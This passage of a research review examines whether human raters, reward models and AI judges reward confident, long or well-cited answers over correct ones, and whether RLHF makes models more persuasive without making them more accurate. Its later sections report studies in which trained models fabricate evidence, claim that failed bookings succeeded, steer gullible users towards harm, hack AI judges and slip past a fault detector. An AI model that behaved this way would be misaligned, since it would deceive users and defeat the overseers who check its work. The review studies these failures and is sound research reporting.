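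It is unclear how well the laboratory findings apply to serious decisions. Most participants in Sah and colleagues' experiments were students, and participants had little to go on except written estimates from a single fictional adviser. Researchers generally find that people give advice too little weight and stay close to their first opinion. But *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of game show decisions, found that contestants gave advice relatively high weight and asked for it more often when more was at stake. Their estimates did not improve much as a result.

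### A confident manner without a claim to certainty

People's opinion of an adviser can depend on how the adviser expresses uncertainty. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, by Gaertig and Simmons, reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability or called one event more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, one exception was that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that people tended to follow advice more when it came with a confidence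 interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability.

So memo A's author may not have lost the board's support by stating 55% confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation suggests high certainty. It also finds that advisers can seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowers their average confidence.

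These results are encouraging for honest advisers, but they don't make approval a better test of correctness. Clients in the 2018 studies rewarded a confident manner, which an adviser with poor analysis can also adopt. A confident manner is also safer for the adviser than an explicit claim, such as a figure of 95%, because it leaves the client no such claim to check later. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed nonverbally, and *Sidestepping the pitfalls of overconfidence with plausible deniability* (Roddel, 2018) describes how people can enjoy the benefits of confidence while avoiding the usual penalty for having too much of it.

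### Delivery and quantity

The best-known experiment on delivery is the "Dr. Fox" lecture, which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published in 1973. Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, gives their hypothesis that a sufficiently impressive lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned, even if its content is irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless. The researchers hired a distinguished-looking actor and gave him an invented biography and a talk titled "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", which consisted of double talk, false logic and irrelevant jokes. Armstrong (1980) reports that he delivered it on three occasions to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. In a questionnaire afterwards, the audience called it clear and stimulating, and nobody had noticed that it was nonsense.

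The design could not show how much content affects ratings, because no comparison group heard the same actor give a talk with real content. Enjoying a lecture is also different from believing that one has learned from it. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video and concluded that the audience had not been "seduced" in the sense Naftulin and colleagues claimed.

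In 1975, Ware and Williams showed 207 students one of six lectures that differed in how much material they covered and how expressively the lecturer delivered it, then gave them a 26-question test. Expressive delivery raised ratings and, as Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* recounts, test scores too, so a student who preferred the expressive lecturer had often chosen the better teacher. But ratings reflected how much material a lecture covered only when the delivery was dull. Students rated expressive lectures with little content about as highly as those with a lot, although they learned less from them. Like the confident advisers whom people didn't bother to check, the expressive lecturer made the audience less sensitive to quality.

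The amount of advice can have a similar effect. In *Tips From the Top* (2022), Levari, Gilbert and Wilson had people play a game and write advice for later players, in studies with more than 8,000 participants in total. Advice from the best performers helped later players no more than advice from others, but recipients believed it had helped more, even though nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The best performers had written more advice, and recipients apparently took the larger amount as a sign that the advice was better. The result may not hold for advisers whose job is to explain an analysis, because the studies tested skill at games, where good players may act on habits that are hard to put into words. The studies do show that people can misjudge advice even after using it, because they never see how they would have done without it.

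### Experts whom somebody scored

Clients can seldom check professional advisers' forecasts against what happened, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock did so in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Typical questions offered three possible outcomes, such as more of something, less of it, or no change. The experts did little better than someone who gave all three equal odds, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends.

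Experts' accuracy depended little on their credentials or experience and more on how they thought. Tetlock, borrowing labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, called experts who explain the world through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas and readily qualify their conclusions "foxes". Foxes were better calibrated, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. The experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. This correlation could arise because editors like bold predictions or because attention makes people bolder. In either case, a client who chooses an adviser by reputation risks choosing an overconfident one.

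Failed forecasts did not make these experts much humbler. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* describes earlier work in which Tetlock collected experts' forecasts. In 1988, for example, he asked Soviet specialists whether the USSR would still exist in 1993. Experts who were at least 80% certain of a forecast were right 45% of the time. Many of those who were wrong said that they had almost been right, for instance because the coup against Gorbachev could have saved Communism, or that prediction is practically impossible anyway. Experts very rarely admitted that their correct forecasts had almost been wrong. A client who hears only the adviser's account of a failure may therefore learn little from it, even after the outcome is known.

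### When the cues deserve trust

People probably rely on confidence because it is sometimes informative. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that confidence and accuracy rose together in many studies where advisers expressed their real confidence, so clients who followed the more confident adviser may have been acting rationally. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a study by Stephenson in which the average correlation between a person's confidence in an answer and its accuracy was 0.48, though they doubt that this extends to eyewitnesses. That figure compares more and less confident answers from the same person, so it does not imply that the more confident of two people is more likely to be right, which is what a client choosing between advisers needs to know.

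Eyewitness research also shows how confidence can stop tracking accuracy. According to Wixted and Wells (2017), witnesses who identify a suspect with high confidence are surprisingly accurate if the police conduct the test properly, while low-confidence identifications are prone to error. This holds only for the first identification. Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications* explains that repeated identifications and other influences can inflate a witness's confidence before the trial, when courts have often asked about it. A strategy memo also reaches the board late, after colleagues have edited it and the firm has committed to a recommendation.

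Incentives can also break the link between confidence and correctness. In one of the experiments that found honest confidence useful, advisers earned money when their clients were right, so they had good reason to say how sure they were. Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn money when clients buy or follow the advice, whether or not it is accurate. Prendergast's yes men were in much the same position. Suppose that half of all recommendations are correct, and that honest advisers sound confident about 80% of their correct ones and 30% of their wrong ones. A confident recommendation is then correct 73% of the time. If half of the advisers learn to sound confident about everything, the figure drops to 58%, and if all of them do, to 50%. At 58%, it is still rational for clients to rely on confidence, but they gain much less from it than they may think.

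Finally, an honest adviser can be confident without any basis for it. Kahneman had documented the errors of expert judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that intuition deserves trust when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough for available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with good feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not. Experts can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions are met, so their confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition deserves trust.

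This makes confidence a less reliable cue for strategic advice, where clients most need it. The obstacles that keep a client from checking an adviser also keep the adviser from learning. Low checkability may therefore also weaken the correlation between confidence and quality, which the earlier model treated as separate from checkability.

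## Do human raters and AI judges reward style over accuracy?

Like clients choosing an adviser, people who rate AI answers often can't tell which answer is right, but they can see cues such as confidence, length and citations. Their mistakes have wider effects than a client's, because a reward model trained on their ratings is used to score millions of answers. But a preference for well-presented answers doesn't show that raters neglect accuracy, since those answers may also be more accurate. Researchers have two ways of separating the effects of style and content.

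The cleaner method changes only the wording of an answer, so only the wording can explain which version evaluators choose. A researcher adds "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer and sees whether evaluators choose that version or the original. This works well for one-line answers but less well for a strategy memo, because rewriting a memo in a humbler tone usually changes what it claims.

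The other method leaves the answers alone and looks for patterns in a large number of votes. It adds a term for style to the formula that reward models use:

P(voter prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(B) − s(A) + γ(x(B) − x(A)))).

Here s is the strength of the model that wrote the answer, x is a feature such as length, and γ is how strongly that feature sways votes. Suppose two models are equally strong, but whichever answer is 100 words longer wins 60% of the time. Then 100γ is about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, and an analyst can subtract that advantage from a wordy model's record. The method can't show why voters favoured the longer answer, because the votes look the same whether they like length itself or the extra information that long answers often contain.

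### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group to score the same texts for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's score the most, much more than factual errors did.

The researchers then varied the tone, using hidden instructions that told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Because such instructions can also change how many errors a model makes, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction on tone,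 while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, but could not say which caused the other. The crowdworkers did not follow every cue of style. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in answers with complex language, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed with complexity, so they missed a cue that would have helped them. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are imperfect, and the models they used are now long out of date.

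In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the origin of overconfident answers and found that the people whose preferences go into training data are biased against expressions of uncertainty. They also showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, and had them choose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. Participants relied on the agent nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. A plain opening such as "The answer is" worked as well as an expression of certainty, so a model can gain a reader's trust just by leaving out expressions of uncertainty.

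Some distrust of hedged answers is reasonable. In the same research, nine models from 2023 were right on 53% of multiple-choice questions when they expressed certainty and on 32% when they expressed doubt. A rater who marks down hedged answers may be responding to this difference in accuracy. To show a bias, a test has to compare ratings of the same answer with and without the hedge.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran that test on five reward models, including one that led a standard ranking. A reward model that can answer the questions should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced how often the models scored it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five also tended to score a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, when they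 should do the opposite. The bias that Zhou and colleagues found in the ratings therefore also appears in reward models that developers could use today.

### What wins votes in public

Visitors who vote on the Chatbot Arena site rarely have an answer key. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) used regression to analyze these votes, with terms for length and for formatting such as headers, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. Adjusting for style moved some small models, including GPT-4o mini, down the ranking and moved other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up. They cautioned that length may correlate with quality, in which case the adjustment also removes deserved credit.

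The ranking became a public controversy in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place on the site, but Meta had released a different version for download. The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, said that style and tone had been an important factor, and tightened their rules. The released version entered the ranking in 32nd place. The gap of thirty places shows how far a developer can raise a model's rank by tuning it for voters, though some of the gap may come from differences other than style.

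*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems that search the web. Voters favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Citations are supposed to make an answer easier to check, and voters could have opened the pages, but the citations seem to have reassured them instead, much as a confident adviser reassured the clients who then didn't pay for feedback. However, this finding is a correlation, and voters may have preferred the heavily cited answers for other reasons.

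### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

The methods so far assume that a vote records a preference the rater really has. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this using choice blindness, a technique in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swap replaced it with a false account that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised that account as specific and accurate.

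Some participants noticed the swaps without objecting. Nine people who had objected to none of theirs described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The swap came after the vote, so the experiment doesn't show that the votes were wrong or that raters prefer style. It does show that a written explanation is poor evidence that a rater had good reasons, which matters because asking raters to justify their choices is an obvious way to keep them careful. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

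Wu then trained reward models on data in which he had randomly swapped some of the labels. The models came to rely on style, even though random errors favour no particular style. In one model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. When votes are less closely tied to quality, a reward model gives more weight to whatever simple feature still predicts them. It may therefore favour long answers more strongly than raters do on questions that raters can barely judge.

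### Biases of AI judges

AI judges have their own biases, although they don't get tired or bored. The best known involve the length of answers, the order in which they appear, and a preference for text similar to the judge's own.

Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems with a correct one, first at a normal length of about 170 words and then padded to almost 480. An older reward model did no better than chance at normal length but strongly favoured the padded solution. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the bias towards long answers, were biased against them and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. A developer who checked only that the new models no longer favoured long answers would have counted the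 correction as a success.

Fein and colleagues also found that the order of the answers affected reward models' scores, and that the models systematically rewarded or penalised text that resembled the writing of particular language models. They cite earlier work by Malik and colleagues, in which reward models ranked text from their own model family slightly higher. This result is hard to interpret because those answers may rank higher for being good, for having a familiar style, or for containing mistakes the reward model would also make.

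AI judges can also respond to how someone disagrees with them. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each one a conflicting answer taken from another model. The models' first answers were right in about half of the cases, and whenever they were wrong, the conflicting answer was right. Sometimes the models compared the two answers side by side, as a judge would, and sometimes a user gave the conflicting answer in conversation. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that exactly half of the first answers were right.

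| How the conflicting answer arrived | Model adopted it | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, for judging | 43.6% | 31% | 56% | 62% |
| From a user, with a full argument | 56.1% | 45% | 66% | 61% |
| From a user, formally, with no argument | 24.1% | 16% | 32% | 58% |
| From a user, as "The answer should be C" | 84.5% | 76% | 93% | 59% |

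The messages in the last two rows both gave only a letter, with no reasons, yet the casual one succeeded more than three times as often as the formal one. Part of the difference may be that the formal version asked the model to consider its earlier analysis. The models' final accuracy hardly varied, because assertive users talked them out of right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. Kim and Khashabi tested the casual wording only in conversation, so their results don't show that a casual tone would win a side-by-side comparison. They do suggest that a board using an AI judge should give it both memos at once instead of arguing with its verdict.

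Wu saw a similar pattern on questions of preference. He asked fifteen AI judges to choose between two answers and then told them, falsely and without any pressure, that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected him. But when he acknowledged the choice and said that he thought the other answer was much better, the typical judge switched 91.4% of the time. (Agreement of this kind, where no answer is known to be right, belongs to the wider subject of sycophancy.)

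### AI judges of advice and research

None of these tests involved advice on what to do, but Atkinson (2026) comes closer in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*. Six automated systems advised on 800 Open University students at four points in a course, recommending a tutor's call, extra material, a reminder, a lighter load or no action. Atkinson wrote a rule that set the correct recommendation for each student, based partly on the student's final result, which the systems couldn't see. A language model judged the written advice of five of the systems without knowing which had produced it.

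In Atkinson's main results, the judge ranked the system with the worst decisions fourth of five, although he claims it ranked highest. That system agreed with his rule in 47.5% to 60.5% of cases, depending on the date, and scored 0.818. The second worst system agreed in 63.4% to 67.2% of cases but scored 0.743. The judge therefore reversed the bottom two, but it still scored both below the three better systems.

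Even the agreement figures are uncertain. Atkinson reports in one part of the paper that a system built on GPT-4o agreed with the rule for 89.8% of students on day 56, and in another part that it agreed for 51.9%. He also reports that the system recommended action for 73.5% of students that day, while the rule called for action for only 29.9%. The system must therefore have disagreed with the rule for at least 43.6% of students, which rules out the higher figure. When Atkinson rewrote the instructions of the second-worst system, its average agreement rose from about 65% to 90%, and its score from the judge also rose.

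Atkinson gives little attention to a more informative comparison. Two of the systems took their decisions from the same program and differed only in which language model wrote the explanation. The judge gave one 0.849 and the other 0.918. This difference comes entirely from the writing, and it is almost as large as the gap between the two worst systems. Some of the difference may be deserved, because the judge also had to assess whether the reasoning was useful to act on.

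Atkinson acknowledges that he used one family of judges on one task, with his own rule as the standard. No student received any of the advice, so the study measures agreement with the rule, not whether the advice would have helped. He also runs the company that develops the system he recommends. The study is at most weak evidence that AI judges reward bad advice, but it is better evidence that their scores for the same decision depend on who writes it up.

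Research papers are a harder test because a paper can look complete even when nobody did the work. In *BadScientist*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write papers reporting experiments it had never run, using presentation tricks to make them convincing, and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The reviewers recommended many for acceptance. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a passing score, so the problem was partly that their scores didn't reflect their criticisms.

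### What statistics can correct

A bias is easiest to remove when researchers can change the feature that causes it without changing the content. For example, a developer can cancel the effect of answer order without knowing which answer is right, by running every comparison twice with the answers swapped and averaging the results.

Fein and colleagues correct hedging and length inside the reward model. The model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. They average these lists over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge, and take the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction p that stands for hedging. The corrected representation is

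h − (p·h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along p. This greatly reduced the biases for length, hedging and order without significantly harming the models' general accuracy. After the correction for hedging, the models scored plain answers higher on questions where they could already pick the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. The reward models apparently held some information about their own reliability, which the bias had hidden.

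The method did little to reduce sycophancy or the preference for particular models' writing. Neither bias seems to correspond to a single direction that researchers can remove without disturbing much else. Even the correction for length depended partly on ground truth, because it required pairs of solutions that differed in length but were both correct. With strategy memos, nobody could confirm that the long and short versions were equally sound.

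Other faults can't be detected from the ratings alone. If raters miss the same errors in assertive answers, they will agree with one another, and a developer may take that agreement as a sign of quality. Hosking and colleagues found good agreement among crowdworkers on factual errors, with a score of 0.64 out of a possible 1. But the crowdworkers were finding too few of these errors, which the researchers discovered only by checking the facts.

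A reward model's performance on ratings held back from training also gives little warning of faulty training labels. In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of the training labels lowered that performance by less than one percentage point. He also swapped half of the labels, which left nothing to learn, and used the resulting model to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The scores it gave its chosen answers rose steadily as the number of options grew, but a model trained on the original labels scored those answers no higher. This second model also only predicted ratings, so it could help detect the random labels but not an error that the original raters shared.

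## Does training on approval make models more convincing without making them more correct?

If a reward model has picked up raters' biases, training a language model with it could make the language model's mistakes harder to notice without making them less frequent. To test this, researchers have to measure approval and correctness separately, before and after training, on questions whose answers they know and the evaluators don't.

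### Better arguments for wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In the first of two tasks, the model answered questions about long stories and articles, averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It had to pick one of two possible answers and argue for it. People who had read the text without a time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test the dataset had for that problem, about 34 on average.

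The researchers trained open models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the stories, they tried two reward models in separate runs, one that predicted whether people would accept an argument about such a text and one that predicted votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. They had seen their evaluators write only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) more strongly than true correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

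After the models were trained, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the story answers. They had the full text and three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from before or after training. Training changed the verdicts, although it barely changed how often the models were correct.

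| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right. Wen et al.'s 2025 abstract says the rate rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs. These are percentage points, as the differences in the first and third rows confirm. In relative terms, the rate rose by about 60% in both cases. After training, evaluators in the first row accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

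The evaluators were no less careful with the trained models' answers. They used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. Afterwards it argued more consistently, and the evidence it invented was more relevant. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

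The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on their trained model.

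When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and the false approval rate rose much less, so training as such did not cause the problem. The programming result depends on only ten people. Nine of them made more errors after the models were trained on approval, which just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the story experiment, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the originals and rated about 86–88% of them as no longer containing enough information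 to determine the answer.

The reward model was given even less during training: the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story. Neither model could usually identify the right answer, so training could reward little except arguments that sounded good. The human evaluators had the full text, but they took part only after training.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither limitation. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, even though that model was given part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out the design from the table.

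Their repaired version gave both models the full story. Llama 2 could not take in texts that long, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before it answered and the reward model knew which quotations really appeared in the story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

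To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that saw no stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories explain most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so either the newer model or the new instructions must have stopped the decline. This contradicts the critics' own summary, which blames the decline entirely on the missing text. The critics also define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. The original claim was broader. It was that approval rose without correctness, whether or not correctness fell, so a run in which accuracy stays near chance doesn't refute it.

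*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately included the flaws in the reward models as part of a "model organism", a system that researchers build to study a problem under controlled conditions. They did not instruct or train the model to deceive, or explicitly reward deception. They argue that training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise. They withheld the story from the reward model because real reviewers have no time to check a long text, and earlier experiments on AI debate had also hidden the text from judges.

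Chandna and colleagues reply that the judges in that earlier work had other help, including a tool that confirmed quotations. A commenter on the forum adds that neither he nor the researchers who cite the paper understood it as a model organism. The paper supports him, since it says it studies "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasts them with rewards designed to fail.

The reply is a poor defence of the paper's claim, but it suggests a use for the result. A reward model that reads an argument without the story is much like a director who reads a memo without the analysis behind it. In terms of the earlier model of sixteen memos, checkability was close to zero in the original training and much higher in the repaired training. The two results are then compatible, because training improved correctness when the reward model could see the evidence and mostly improved the arguments when it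 could not. But the original figures don't measure how much RLHF misleads people when the reward comes from someone who has read the text.

The critics do not dispute that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the flaws greatly inflated the effect. They did not repeat the human study, and they retrained the story model with only one of the two reward models. They did not retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such issues explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger half of the original evidence. However, its reward came from two easy tests that stood in for a hurried reviewer, so it does not directly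 show the effect of a reward model trained on human preferences.

### A shop assistant that nearly always says yes

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model's claims still depend on the information it has. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. In the main test, an AI assistant advises shoppers who want a certain feature, such as a high-resolution screen, but can see products' prices and not their features. The researchers vary whether the assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or is inconclusive. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

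| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so before training, a shopper who was told that the feature was present could be 73% sure that the assistant had information to support this. After training, the shopper could be only 39% sure, barely more than the 33% they could have assumed without asking. Meanwhile, the share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

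The drop could mean that the model had lost track of the facts or that it had stopped reporting them. To distinguish these, Liang and colleagues define a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|.

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement when it answers a multiple-choice question about it, and y is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. An honest adviser and a consistent liar both score near 0, because the claims of both depend on the truth, though the liar's do so in reverse. An adviser whose claims are unrelated to his beliefs scores near 1. Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. If they are right, giving such a model better information would do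 little to improve its advice.

They also estimated how much different kinds of misleading answers harmed shoppers. Unsupported claims did about as much harm after training as before. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A reviewer who checked each sentence for accuracy would find nothing wrong with an answer like that. Paltering became almost twice as harmful after training, as the associated loss rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale of how well a purchase served the shopper.

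The shop is an extreme case, because the shopper can't check the answer before rating it. The trained models came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (2025), which found that satisfaction rose steadily under standard RLHF while the true value of users' choices fell sharply. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, Liang and colleagues found much smaller increases, about 8–10% for each of the four kinds of misleading language they measured. An AI judge labeled these answers and agreed with the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed with one another about what counted as misleading.

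### Rewarding what users like

Paid raters usually judge answers to somebody else's question, while users judge answers to their own and in doing so may reveal what they would like to hear. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied training on user feedback. They started with a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to behave safely, then retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

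In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues admit that the second setting is unrealistic.

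In a more worrying experiment, which used conversations that resembled therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users gullible enough to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, and had the rest reward sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the gullible users and gave the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training, and a developer who looked only at average behaviour would have missed the fault.

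The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data, though it did improve scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about the result, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so reading the reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard.

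No real person took part in these experiments, but user feedback seems to have had a similar effect in at least one real case, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users because the model normally knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A consultancy that writes for a board whose views it already knows is more like a model trained on user feedback than one trained on paid raters' feedback.

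### Training against AI judges

Several experiments from 2026 replace human evaluators with AI judges, which makes it easier to track approval and correctness throughout training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained on the verdicts of a judge that had no answer key. The model's accuracy stayed at about 20%, while the judge came to overrate it by 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap cannot exceed one minus the accuracy, which is 0.80 here, so the judge was accepting almost everything. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overrated by at most 0.10, so the danger is greatest on questions that a model mostly gets wrong.

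When the researchers required approval from three judges, each from a different model family, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. Training the model against the three judges together did not help. When the researchers instead rewarded answers for matching the correct one, the judge's ratings did not become inflated, which suggests that rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) shows why that kind of control is important. Two small models were trained on arithmetic problems with an AI judge's approval as the reward, and neither became detectably more accurate in its most likely answers. The judge accepted one well-written answer that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Rewarding correct answers directly raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so for this model the judge's approval was the obstacle. The smaller model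 showed no clear improvement under either reward, and may have been unable to learn the task in the time available. Flat accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence against approval as a reward. The original story experiment had the same weakness, since a model that sees only a tenth of a story cannot learn to answer questions about the rest.

Training models on a tougher audience may not make them more correct if they are rewarded only for persuading it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to change the beliefs of simulated listeners. With stubborn listeners, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained on stubborn listeners used false information in almost every conversation, compared with 73% for models trained on neutral ones. The stubborn listeners resisted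 without checking anything, which gave the models more reason to invent evidence. The models were rewarded for persuasion itself, which is a more direct incentive than approval.

### What holds for raters, users and current training methods

The evidence that training on paid raters' feedback makes models more convincing without making them more correct is weaker than the title of Wen and colleagues' paper suggests. Their story experiment shows that real people approve more wrong answers after a model has trained on a reward that cannot detect correctness. Only their programming experiment suggests that this can also happen when the reward partly tracks correctness, but it used ten students and a model that is now old. Testing human evaluators on the repaired version would best settle the dispute, but nobody involved has done this.

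User feedback is riskier because a model can adapt its answers to the person who rates them, and users often rate an answer before they learn its consequences. Models can learn to exploit this within a few rounds of simulated training, but the simulations can't establish how often it happens with real users, most of whom may not reward bad advice.

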